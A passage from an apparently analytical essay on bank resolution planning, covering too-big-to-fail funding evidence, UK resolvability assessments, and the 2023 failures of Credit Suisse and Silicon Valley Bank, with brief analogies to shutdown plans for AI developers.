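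| Bank | Estimated rise in cost of capital, basis points | Implied cost, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 76 | 14.2 |
| Bank of America | 43 | 9.2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 | 6.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 51 | 4.7 |
| Morgan Stanley | 32 | 2.4 |
| Wells Fargo | 9 | 1.2 |
| Discover Financial | 88 | 0.6 |
| State Street | 3 | 0.1 |

The results for individual banks fit this interpretation less well. Discover, a credit card company with $69 billion in assets, had the largest increase, though few people would have expected the government to rescue it. State Street, a global systemically important bank, had almost no increase. The dollar total also depends heavily on a few banks, with about a third of it coming from Citigroup.

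The comparison is difficult partly because no small bank resembles JPMorgan Chase. Even after weighting, the stand-ins had on average less than a quarter of the stock-market value of the banks they represented. Cetorelli and Traina acknowledge that stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules could also have raised large banks' costs. To separate the effect of resolution planning, they rely partly on differences in when banks of different sizes filed their first plans. But those dates all fell between July 2012 and December 2013, and the data are annual, so this helps only a little.

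Capital rules could have produced much of the 22-point rise by leading banks to use more equity, which costs more than debt. Equity made up about 11% of these banks' funding, so the estimated 80-point rise in its cost accounts for only about 9 points. By the end of the period, the banks had also reduced their leverage by about 1.5% compared with their stand-ins. Equity cost them roughly 10% a year and debt roughly 1%, so that shift alone would add about 12 points to their average cost of funding, even if expectations of bailouts had not changed. This is a rough calculation, and the shift was smaller in the earlier years. Cetorelli and Traina argue instead that lower leverage makes banks safer and should therefore make their funding cheaper, which would make 22 points an underestimate.

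Oddly, the effect was also clearer in equity than in debt. The bailouts of 2008 and 2009 generally wiped out shareholders while creditors got their money back, as Duffie (2020) observed in *Still Too Big to Fail?*. Creditors would therefore have the most to lose if bailouts ended, yet the estimated rise in the cost of non-deposit debt was small and imprecise. This may be because much of this debt is short-term and secured, so its cost responds little to the risk of failure. Shareholders also benefit from cheap borrowing for as long as the bank survives. The 22-point estimate is consistent with living wills having reduced the subsidy, but it is weak evidence that they caused the reduction.

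### Whether investors still expect bailouts

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that large US banks' wholesale borrowing (borrowing from professional investors) became about 170% more expensive after the financial crisis for a given risk of insolvency. They modelled six banks using their accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. Afterwards this rose to around 10% and eventually to as much as 20%, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). A bailout remained about 87% likely on average.

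A bank's borrowing costs can rise sharply even if lenders become only slightly less confident that the government would rescue it. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its creditors would lose half their money without a rescue. Their expected loss on a $1 million loan is $250 a year if they think a rescue is 95% likely and $650 if they think it is 87% likely, an increase of 160%.

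The decline in the bailout probability that investors assume is better established than its current level. In his 2020 article, Duffie reported from an earlier version of the same research that the probability had fallen from 65% to about 20%. In the published version, it fell from about 95% to between 80% and 90%. If the published estimates are right, investors still expect the next large bank to be rescued, but if the earlier ones are right, they do not.

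The timing suggests living wills did not start the decline. The chance of no bailout jumped soon after 2008, when the government let Lehman fail, but banks did not file the first plans until July 2012. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) found a similar pattern in the losses investors expected if a bank defaulted. Expected losses were about 10% before the crisis, rose to roughly 40% in 2007–09, stayed near 30% for much of the 2010s and were about 20% by 2020. They peaked before any bank had filed a plan and fell while the plans were supposedly improving.

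Falasconi also tried to separate the effect of bailout expectations from those of other changes. In his model, if investors think bailouts are less likely, borrowing costs rise but banks respond by taking on less debt, so default risk falls. If banks' assets get worse, both borrowing costs and default risk rise. The premium that large US banks paid on unsecured debt rose 34 points, and he attributes 28 points of that to lower bailout expectations. Weaker assets added about 18 points, and tighter capital requirements subtracted about 12. He connects the change in expectations to Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act.

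The Financial Stability Board's international comparison was more cautious, finding that systemically important banks' funding advantage over other banks had declined since 2012 but had not fallen below its pre-crisis level. That level may be a misleading benchmark, because investors before the crisis underestimated how risky banks were and so had little reason to value the prospect of a rescue.

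Its best evidence is that, since 2014, the cost of insuring a parent company's debt against default has risen relative to the cost of insuring its operating subsidiaries' debt. Parent and subsidiaries share the same management and businesses, so a general change in the group's health cannot easily explain the rise. Investors seem to expect losses to fall on the parent's creditors, as single point of entry requires. But that expectation may come more from the strategy, the new debt and the law than from the quality of any bank's plan.

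### British tests of banks' capabilities

Banks' capabilities are easier to connect with resolution planning. The Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework makes banks explain how they would restructure themselves after failing, which a capital rule does not. Smith lists the framework's three required outcomes: adequate financial resources, the ability to keep operating while restructuring, and effective communication and coordination. She also says banks have increasingly used fire drills and simulations since the framework began in 2019.

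The Bank of England's first public assessment, *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022), covered eight firms. According to The Irish Times' *Bank of England highlights UK bank shortcomings in plans to fail safely* (2022), the Bank found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered and ordered them to fix problems that included how they would fund themselves in trouble and keep serving customers. The South China Morning Post reported that HSBC and Standard Chartered had trouble identifying and projecting their available collateral, and that doubts remained about how quickly they could restructure. These problems resemble the weaknesses that US supervisors found in Citigroup's data and forecasts. Four other firms needed smaller improvements, and only Santander UK had no material issues.

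By August 2024, Standard Chartered was the only firm with a shortcoming, in its ability to plan a restructuring. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Virgin Money UK needed further improvements, while Nationwide, NatWest and Santander UK had no material issues, according to The Independent. In *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024), the Bank of England said it planned to move its third assessment back a year, to 2026–27.

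The banks probably improved, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In 2024 the Bank of England followed up the earlier problems and tested for the first time how preparations worked in practice, but it concentrated on one of the three outcomes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes second resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024). It was also judging the success of its own programme. Standard Chartered, a large international bank, still could not satisfy the Bank of England that it was ready to restructure, two years after being publicly criticised. This finding is informative because the Bank of England had less reason to exaggerate a continuing problem than an improvement.

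### Banks that are still large and complex

Sceptics can point out that the largest banks are still enormous. The Financial Stability Board found that the reforms had not been large enough to change the distribution of bank sizes, which still consisted of a few giants and many small and medium-sized banks. Systemically important banks lost some of their domestic market share between 2010 and 2018, mostly before 2015, but the global banks' share grew in Europe. Governments also kept using public money to support failing small and medium-sized banks, even in countries with well-developed resolution laws.

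The article *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, which includes its author's response to the consultation, acknowledges progress but identifies important gaps. These concern banks with essential operations in several countries, funding during a resolution, the valuation of a failed bank's assets, the need for government financial backing, and the politics of imposing losses. A bank can do little about most of these in its own plan.

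Defenders of the reforms can reply that the plans were meant to make failure manageable, not to shrink banks. A large bank with accurate data and plenty of loss-absorbing debt may be easier to resolve than a smaller one with neither. Duffie adds that more expensive funding has made the largest US banks much less willing to expand. These are good answers to the complaint about size but less convincing on complexity, because resolving a bank with subsidiaries in 44 jurisdictions requires many authorities to cooperate at once. In its final report, the Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced systemic risk and produced net benefits for society, but acknowledged that it had to rely on indirect evidence because so few banks had gone through resolution.

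### Writing a plan and having it refused

No group of large banks wrote plans without a supervisor reading them, so nobody can measure the effect of writing a plan on its own. But writing about a capability did not reliably give a bank that capability, and banks often fixed a weakness after an outsider had found it. Citigroup had been filing plans for more than a decade when the 2023 derivatives test exposed its weak forecasting, and it reported a new system only after that. HSBC and Lloyds cleared their shortcomings after the Bank of England had published them.

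Supervisors did not always need to penalize a bank to get it to change. In December 2016 US regulators rejected Wells Fargo's plan and barred it from acquiring non-bank subsidiaries, but Citigroup began correcting problems without a joint finding against its plan. The threat of a later rejection or the embarrassment of a public letter may have been enough.

Writing a plan probably helped a bank most by showing it how it was organized, including which company employs the staff, which contracts would end if it failed and which subsidiaries serve no purpose. An AI developer that had to write a shutdown plan would probably learn similar things about its suppliers, its customers and the copies of its model weights. A supervisor would have to test the plan, and be able to reject the result, to find out whether the developer could carry it out. Banks issued loss-absorbing debt because the law required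 it, and a separate rule would likewise have to require the developer to set aside money for a shutdown.

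## Credit Suisse, March 2023

Gould is right that Credit Suisse did not follow its plan when it failed, but the plan was usable. On Sunday 19 March 2023, Swiss officials had the documents for resolving the bank ready to sign. Instead, they helped UBS, the country's other large bank, buy Credit Suisse. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), authorities had never before come so close to resolving a global systemically important bank. The case is therefore the best test so far of such a plan, even though nobody carried the plan out.

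### What Switzerland had prepared

Credit Suisse wrote a recovery plan, which the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, approved. FINMA, which is also the resolution authority, wrote the global resolution plan. That plan used a single point of entry approach, so FINMA would have acted only on the holding company at the top of a group of more than 1,100 companies.

Swiss law also requires an emergency plan for the services that matter most to the Swiss economy, mainly domestic deposits, lending and payments. Credit Suisse had moved these services into a separate Swiss bank with its own licence, so they could continue if the rest of the group went bankrupt.

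The holding company had issued two kinds of debt to absorb losses. Holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds can lose their money before a bank enters resolution, for instance if it needs extraordinary state support. Bail-in bonds turn into shares once resolution begins. Cancelling the AT1 bonds and converting the bail-in bonds would have added about 73 billion Swiss francs (CHF) to the group's capital, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023).

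FINMA assessed these preparations every year. Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that Credit Suisse received full marks for its resolution planning in the assessment for 2022. FINMA published that assessment five weeks after the rescue. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023) explains that the assessment does not cover the events of March 2023.

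Switzerland still had no public liquidity backstop, which is a government-guaranteed credit line from the central bank to a bank in resolution. The Financial Stability Board had recommended one in 2016, and FINMA and the Swiss National Bank had called for one by 2018. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, did not settle the main features of a bill until spring 2022, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024).

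### The run of October 2022

Credit Suisse had been losing its clients' confidence for years. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee calculated that the bank lost CHF 32.3 billion between 2012 and 2022 and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay over the same period.

On 1 October 2022, a tweet about problems at an unnamed investment bank set off a run. Clients had about CHF 370 billion on deposit at the end of September and withdrew CHF 138 billion by the end of the year, much of it in October. The run was worst abroad. Deposits fell by 81% in the Americas and by 24% in Switzerland, where the emergency plan was meant to keep services going. The bank survived because it had built up about CHF 230 billion of cash and assets it could sell quickly.

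Credit Suisse's recovery plan worked badly when the bank needed it. The bank could not sell businesses at the prices the plan assumed, and it could not find buyers for some of them in time. Its managers refused to sell parts of the wealth management division or float its Swiss bank on the stock market, because those businesses were central to their strategy. They also decided against borrowing from the central bank because they feared that clients would see it as a sign of weakness. FINMA had approved the plan because it met the legal requirements. The regulator has since said that it will put more weight on whether a bank can carry out its planned measures in time.

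Credit Suisse also had trouble forecasting its cash. It needed several weeks to estimate how a credit rating downgrade would affect its liquidity, and it regularly underestimated withdrawals. Citigroup showed a similar weakness in the 2023 derivatives test, but Credit Suisse showed it during an actual run, despite having full marks for resolution planning.

FINMA then pushed the bank to prepare for an emergency sale of the whole group, which its recovery plan did not cover. FINMA asked for a list of possible buyers and a virtual data room. The bank complied only after repeated interventions.

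Meanwhile, FINMA drafted the orders for a resolution. In November 2022, about 70 people from Swiss and foreign authorities took part in an exercise in which the bank had to value itself as if it were being resolved. FINMA judged the bank's data good. By early February 2023, it considered the resolution documents 90% ready and expected to need seven to ten days to finish them.

### Five days in March

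The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March made investors nervous about other banks. On 14 March, Credit Suisse published a delayed annual report that admitted material weaknesses in its financial controls. The next day its largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more, and the share price fell by 30%.

| March 2023 | Deposits withdrawn, CHF billion | New central bank lending, CHF billion |
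|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | 48 |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | 20 |

Clients withdrew almost CHF 45 billion in the five days. On the Wednesday evening, FINMA and the central bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, but this did not slow the withdrawals. Without Friday's loan, the bank would have become insolvent by midday. On Sunday morning, its treasury department told FINMA that the bank needed about CHF 100 billion to open safely on Monday.

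That evening UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. If UBS lost more than CHF 5 billion on a set of hard-to-value assets, the government would cover up to CHF 9 billion of further losses. The government used an emergency decree to suspend the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of CHF 16.5 billion. The central bank lent another CHF 100 billion on Monday, which brought its total lending to CHF 168 billion.

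The public did not lose money on either guarantee. Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

### The options that weekend

FINMA lists four options that the authorities had worked on since the autumn.

| Option | Who would bear the losses | State of preparation on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to UBS | AT1 holders lose everything, shareholders most of their investment; the state covers some possible losses | Data room ready, terms agreed that day |
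| Resolution with bail-in | Shareholders and AT1 holders lose everything; bail-in bondholders become the owners | Orders ready to sign |
| Public ownership | AT1 holders lose everything; the state takes on the bank's risks | Examined again that weekend, but never a priority |
| Bankruptcy, with the Swiss emergency plan | Shareholders and the group's creditors | Orders drafted, but not pursued after 16 March |

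In a resolution, FINMA would have replaced the chair of the board, and it had already identified a successor. The bank would have sold or closed most of its investment banking business. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the ratio it had reported in mid-2022. But converting debt into equity would not have produced any cash, so a resolution would have needed the same kind of central bank support as the sale to UBS.

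FINMA argued that mergers were familiar, whereas nobody had tried a bail-in on this scale, and that a takeover by a trusted bank would restore confidence at once. It added that the bail-in bonds could still absorb losses if the merger failed to stabilise the bank, but that only bankruptcy would be left if a resolution failed.

This comparison is a good reason to try a sale first, but it applies whenever a failing bank has a strong and willing buyer, so authorities will probably resolve a giant bank only when they cannot find one. Switzerland probably could not find a buyer for UBS, which is now its only global bank, because no Swiss rival could absorb it.

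The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, gave a more political reason. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), she did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank. Every government would face the same difficulty until one had closed such a bank. The first government asked to carry out a large AI developer's shutdown plan might be reluctant for the same reason.

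Nobody had prepared a sale of Credit Suisse to UBS through resolution. FINMA could have used its resolution powers to cancel the shares and AT1 bonds, impose some losses on other bondholders if necessary, and transfer the business to UBS. Credit Suisse would then have had a trusted buyer, and losses would have fallen in the normal order. The authorities had not planned for this because of the bank's size and complexity, and FINMA regarded the transfer power as mainly for smaller domestic banks. The resolution plan therefore provided for Credit Suisse to continue alone, but when the crisis came the authorities wanted a buyer.

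### Was the plan usable?

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities an alternative they could carry out. Foreign authorities received English translations of the documents on the Saturday morning and confirmed that they would support a resolution. FINMA says it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the banks had not reached an agreement on Sunday afternoon. But the Financial Stability Board wrote the standards and FINMA wrote the plan, so both had an interest in finding that their own work was good. Their evidence shows that officials could have started a resolution, but not that it would have saved the bank.

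One doubt concerns US securities law, which treats converting bail-in bonds into shares as a sale. American investors held a significant part of the bonds, so Credit Suisse would have had to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Because the SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, the bank would have relied on its own lawyers' opinion. FINMA had found a method that it expected to comply with the law, but SEC staff told the Financial Stability Board that a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures in a weekend. UBS also had to meet US requirements for the shares it issued in the merger, but it had almost three months to do so. The legal risk seems more likely to have led to lawsuits afterwards than to have stopped the bank from reopening on Monday.

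The Swiss authorities also feared that losses for bondholders would spread panic to other banks, a week after the American bank failures. Others thought this less likely. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large global investors, who mostly thought that markets had expected a resolution with losses for bondholders and saw Credit Suisse's problems as specific to that bank. A Swiss expert group heard similar views from most of its interviewees. Both groups were interviewed after markets had calmed down, when the danger was easier to dismiss. But the merger also frightened investors. After FINMA wiped out Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, authorities including the Bank of England had to reassure investors in other banks' AT1 bonds.

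The lack of a liquidity backstop was the most serious gap in the prepared plan, which had depended for years on a credit line that did not exist. On 15 March, Swiss law still had no way to provide the money that a resolution would need. The government created one by emergency ordinance the next day, so by Sunday a shortage of cash was no longer a reason to prefer the sale, which used the same kind of support.

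Clients might also not have trusted the bank after a resolution. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout the run, and clients left anyway. Even a capital ratio of 44% might not have brought them back to a bank with the same name and most of the same managers. FINMA admits that resolution planning concentrated on capital losses, and that from autumn 2022 it had to adapt the plans to fast runs.

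FINMA could probably have carried out the resolution on 19 March, in large part because of work done after October. Before the crisis, it had assumed it would have two to four weeks' warning to finish its documents. In March it had only a few days, and the plan was ready because the bank had survived its first run in October, which gave officials five months to prepare. If the March withdrawals had come in October, FINMA would have had neither finished orders nor a completed valuation exercise. The Financial Stability Board's verdict on the unused plan is therefore too generous, though calling the plan a failure goes too far.

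### What the preparation was worth

The prepared resolution probably made the sale easier to negotiate. Credit Suisse's directors knew that FINMA could act without their consent and that their shareholders would then get nothing, which made a sale for CHF 3 billion more attractive. FINMA believes this was a strong incentive for the bank. The threat had less force against UBS, which could walk away and see how much the authorities wanted a deal. The loss guarantee suggests UBS used this advantage.

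Other preparations helped more directly. FINMA says that without the data room, UBS would hardly have had time to examine what it was buying. Officials had also rehearsed how FINMA would confirm to the central bank that Credit Suisse was solvent, which was a condition for emergency loans. The government could create the backstop overnight because civil servants had already drafted much of the legislation.

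Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, said the restructuring and emergency plans had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier, according to FX News Group's *Swiss regulator publishes annual assessment of systemically important institutions for 2022*. That is fair, but the bank did not write the resolution orders, and it wrote the plan for an emergency sale unwillingly. Most of what proved useful in March was information, rehearsals and draft laws that officials had demanded or produced.

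### The inquiry and the capital figures

The Swiss Parliament's investigation committee blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse and credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis (Swiss Parliament, 2024). It was much more critical of the authorities' actions before the crisis.

In 2017, FINMA granted a "regulatory filter" to Credit Suisse's parent bank, the company between the holding company and the operating subsidiaries. The filter let the parent bank calculate its regulatory capital without applying an accounting change that would have reduced the value of its subsidiaries. Without the filter, the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, far short of the legal minimum. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found the filter lawful but inappropriate, because FINMA had interpreted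 its legal basis too broadly. The committee also found that the filter let the parent bank appear adequately capitalised until the end and meant that FINMA did not have to order earlier or larger capital injections. FINMA later accepted the criticism that it had not limited the filter's size or duration.

Recovery plans depend on capital figures because managers and supervisors use these figures to decide when a bank is in trouble. Credit Suisse's supervisor had agreed to a figure that made the parent bank look stronger than it was. An earlier demand for capital might not have saved Credit Suisse, but it could have forced the bank to raise money or sell businesses before the first run, when prices would have been better.

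### The ruling on the AT1 bonds

The sale upset the usual order of losses. AT1 bondholders lost everything, while shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received CHF 3 billion. A resolution would have wiped out both groups.

About 3,000 bondholders filed more than 360 complaints in Switzerland, and others sued in New York, according to DLA Piper (2025). FINMA argued that its order was a political act to protect the state and that judges could not review it, but Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument. In a test case decided on 1 October 2025, the court found that the write-off had no legal basis and revoked FINMA's order, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025).

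The court held that the bonds' conditions for a write-off had not been met, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital in March 2023. It also found the relevant article of the emergency ordinance unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025). FINMA and the Financial Stability Board had maintained that state support triggered the write-off under the bonds' terms.

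The bondholders have not got their money back. The court did not decide whether to reverse the write-off (Insurance Journal, *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling*, 2025), and FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. On 22 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court suspended the other Swiss cases until the Supreme Court rules (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025).

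The authorities chose the sale partly because they thought it legally safer than an untested bail-in, but more than two years later a court struck down part of it. A resolution might have led to just as many lawsuits, especially in the United States, but FINMA would have been using powers that parliament had granted in advance instead of relying partly on an ordinance only days old.

### Reform in Switzerland

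The government was slow to make the emergency measures permanent. The bill for a public liquidity backstop was still before parliament in December 2024, 21 months after the rescue. The inquiry also called for rules that take more account of a Swiss bank's international business. The Federal Council (2024) replied that the inquiry's work largely confirmed the reforms the government had already planned.

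FINMA wants the power to fine banks, intervene earlier and hold individual senior managers responsible. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points for the bank to fix, but the bank's underlying weaknesses remained. The planned powers would let FINMA do more than issue demands, though Credit Suisse's record suggests that FINMA would also have to use them sooner.

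UBS became larger and harder to resolve when it absorbed Credit Suisse. FINMA suspended its annual approval of UBS's recovery and emergency plans and asked the bank to revise them, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*. FINMA still considered UBS resolvable through single point of entry, but wanted new laws to give the authorities more options.

Credit Suisse's emergency plan would have protected its Swiss services but would probably have bankrupted the parent bank, as Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025) points out. In November 2025, the law firm described a proposal for a separate resolution plan for the parent, which could give officials an alternative to bankruptcy if they decided against a bail-in of the whole group. They would still need a source of cash that the law already provides, and they would have to be willing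 to use an untried plan.

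## Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

US officials had about two days to deal with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whereas Swiss officials had five months to prepare for the end of Credit Suisse. SVB was a California bank with about $200 billion in assets and many technology companies among its customers. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and on Friday California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. By Sunday evening the government had promised to protect every depositor in full. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) argues from this episode and from Credit Suisse that officials will not follow resolution plans in a panic.

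### The plan SVB had filed

SVB was too small to need a section 165(d) plan, which the law generally requires only from groups with at least $250 billion in assets. It did have to file a plan under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks, explaining how the FDIC could resolve the bank itself with the powers it has long used on failed banks.

The FDIC introduced the insured-bank rule in 2012 for banks with $50 billion or more in assets, but suspended it in 2018 while it considered changes. In January 2021 it ended the suspension only for banks with at least $100 billion. SVB passed that size in 2021 and filed its first plan in December 2022. The bank described its failure as unlikely and gave the FDIC several options, including selling the bank whole or in parts.

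Three months later, the FDIC had not finished reviewing the plan or given SVB any feedback, according to its *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024), the stricter rule it adopted after the crisis. The FDIC was no better prepared for the failures of two other large banks that spring.

| Bank | Date of failure | Insured-bank plan | What the FDIC did |
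|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March 2023 | First plan filed, review unfinished | Set up a bridge bank, then sold it to First Citizens |
| Signature Bank | 12 March 2023 | First plan not due until June 2023 | Set up a bridge bank, then sold its business |
| First Republic | 1 May 2023 | Plan filed, review unfinished | Sold it directly to JPMorgan Chase |

The FDIC says it lacked important information for finding buyers for SVB and Signature, and that thorough, current plans would have helped. It wrote this while defending a stricter rule. SVB had filed a plan, but the FDIC still lacked the information it needed. Either officials had not had time to use the plan or it contained the wrong kind of information, and the FDIC's leaders have since disagreed about which problem to fix.

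### A two-day run

More than 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. More than 40% of its assets were classified as held-to-maturity, which lets a bank keep bonds on its books at cost while their market price falls. Many of these were long-dated bonds that lost value each time the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. SVB would realize those losses only if it had to sell the bonds. Once depositors doubted that it could avoid selling, each had a good reason to withdraw before the others, because those who waited might not get all their money back.

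In 1984, Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost about 30% of its funding in ten days, which people at the time considered a fast run. SVB closed two days after its announcement.

The FDIC normally looks for buyers before a bank fails, takes the bank over on a Friday evening and reopens it under a new owner on Monday. SVB failed too quickly for the FDIC to look for buyers in advance. Even after receiving bids, staff often needed days to work out which was cheapest, because the FDIC's computer model ran on outdated code and they had to enter much of the data manually. Plan reviews took even longer, and SVB's first plan was only three months old when the bank failed.

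### The systemic risk exception

The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually makes it hard to protect uninsured depositors. Suppose a failed bank has $100 billion of deposits, of which $10 billion are insured, and its assets will fetch $90 billion. If the FDIC pays only the insured depositors, it spends $10 billion, takes over their claims and recovers $9 billion, so the fund loses $1 billion. The uninsured depositors lose the other $9 billion. If the FDIC protects everyone, the fund bears the whole $10 billion shortfall. The smaller the insured share of a bank's deposits, the more the fund saves by not protecting the rest, and SVB's insured share was very small.

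The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC depart from the least-cost rule. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. The FDIC can then cover uninsured deposits, but it must recover any resulting loss to the deposit insurance fund through a special charge on the banking industry.

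Officials approved the exception for both SVB and Signature that weekend. Depositors had started to run on other banks of similar size, many of which also had large losses on their bonds. If SVB's business customers had lost money, or had been unable to pay their staff on Monday, uninsured depositors elsewhere would have had more reason to withdraw their money. Prominent investors were also publicly demanding a rescue. That Sunday, the Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks one-year loans against their bonds so they could pay depositors without selling the bonds at a loss.

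Using Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act would have required the same three approvals, so the voting rules do not explain why officials preferred a guarantee.

### The bridge bank and the sale

The FDIC moved all of SVB's deposits, insured and uninsured, into a bridge bank (a temporary bank under its control). This kept accounts open while it looked for a buyer. On 26 March it announced a sale to First Citizens, a much smaller bank from North Carolina, which took over the deposits and loans. The FDIC agreed to share some future losses. It estimated at the time that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. In most recent years, all bank failures together have cost the fund about $1 billion or less.

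Customers kept leaving the bridge banks even after the government guaranteed their deposits. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) compared a bridge bank to a melting ice cube because it loses customers and value every day until someone buys it. The guarantee assured depositors that they would be paid but gave them no reason to stay with a bank that had no permanent owner.

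The three failures also left the FDIC owing the Federal Reserve $273 billion, which it took nearly nine months to repay in full. The Federal Reserve charged a penalty rate, and Hill estimates that the penalty alone cost roughly $1 billion. The FDIC raised cheaper money through a government financing agency, but the first such deal came six months after the failures. Hill wants the FDIC to be able to complete one within days. None of these banks had a section 165(d) plan, but a plan that covered only the bank's own cash would not have solved this problem, because the FDIC ran short of ready money too.

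First Republic was another large bank with an unreviewed plan, but it managed its cash for several weeks before it failed. That gave the FDIC time to seek bids and sell the bank to JPMorgan Chase, which took over the deposits, without needing a bridge bank.

British officials had to deal with SVB's UK subsidiary over the same weekend that American officials were dealing with its parent. They prepared both a modified insolvency and a transfer to a buyer, and then sold the bank to HSBC. Smith says that this flexibility was essential, and that an insolvency could have interrupted the payments of customers who relied on their accounts, even if deposit insurance later paid them. Insolvency would have been the usual strategy for a bank that small, but its customers' need to make payments mattered more than its size. A 2025 law also lets the Bank of England use money from the deposit protection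 scheme to recapitalise a small failing bank and recover the cost from the industry.

### Zhang's argument

Zhang objects mainly that the Dodd-Frank regime deals with one company at a time. He thinks that can work when a company gets into trouble through its own unusual mistakes, as Continental Illinois did. In a general panic, though, depositors doubt many banks at once, and winding one down in an orderly way does not reassure customers of the rest. Zhang points out that the measures that calmed earlier panics covered whole markets, as deposit insurance did after 1933 and the Federal Reserve's lending programmes did in 2008.

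Zhang adds that officials cannot tell an isolated failure from a general panic while it is happening. SVB's exceptional share of uninsured deposits suggested that its problems were isolated, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. An official who tries an untested method and is wrong may cause a financial crisis, so officials choose the guarantee they have used before. Zhang concludes that each rescue makes the next one more likely, because investors and depositors learn to expect rescues.

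SVB is weaker evidence for this than Zhang suggests. He says officials "threw out the resolution playbook" and could have used Title I or Title II. But SVB had no section 165(d) plan under Title I, and Zhang himself notes that Title II does not cover insured banks. The FDIC could at most have used Title II on SVB's parent company, while the run was on the bank. The FDIC did use its ordinary resolution powers to put the bank into receivership, keep it running and sell it, but officials set aside the rule that would have left uninsured depositors with losses.

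It is also unfair to expect a plan for one bank to stop a panic. The Federal Reserve's lending programme could help the banks that were still open, but someone had to keep SVB's accounts working and find the bank a buyer. Zhang accepts that governments need tools for single companies as well as for the whole system. The remaining disagreement is over whether officials will ever use the Dodd-Frank tools.

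His argument is strongest on who bears the losses. If a plan depends on uninsured depositors losing money, officials will probably abandon it in a panic, because those losses frighten depositors at other banks. The eight largest US banking groups have long-term bonds, issued by the parent company, that take losses before depositors do. If SVB's parent had been required to issue, say, $25 billion of such bonds and pass the money down to the bank, the bonds could have covered a $20 billion loss without the deposit insurance fund or the depositors paying. The bank would still have needed cash quickly, and frightened customers might have left anyway. But SVB's failure is at least as much evidence against exempting banks of its size from these rules as against the rules themselves.

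Credit Suisse is harder for the regime's defenders to explain, because it had the bonds and the finished plan, and Swiss officials still chose a sale. This supports Zhang's claim that officials avoid untried methods, even when a bank's problems are mostly its own.

Zhang proposes that Congress extend the regime to financial groups with perhaps $25 billion in assets, which would cover at least 85 groups, so that officials can practise on less dangerous failures. He compares this with emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six programmes in the 2008 crisis but only two months to set up thirteen in 2020, when staff could copy the earlier ones.

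Practice would probably help, but lowering the threshold would not provide much. Title II applies only if an ordinary insolvency would seriously harm US financial stability, and officials could rarely conclude that about a $25 billion company. Most regional banking groups also keep nearly all their assets in the insured bank, which Title II excludes. Congress would have to change those conditions too for officials to get much more practice.

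### What the FDIC changed

The FDIC first responded to the 2023 failures with a 2024 rule that increased its requirements for resolution plans. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets had to file full plans built around an identified strategy, normally a bridge bank, while banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion had to file more limited information. The rule also strengthened the test of whether a plan was credible and expanded the testing of banks' capabilities.

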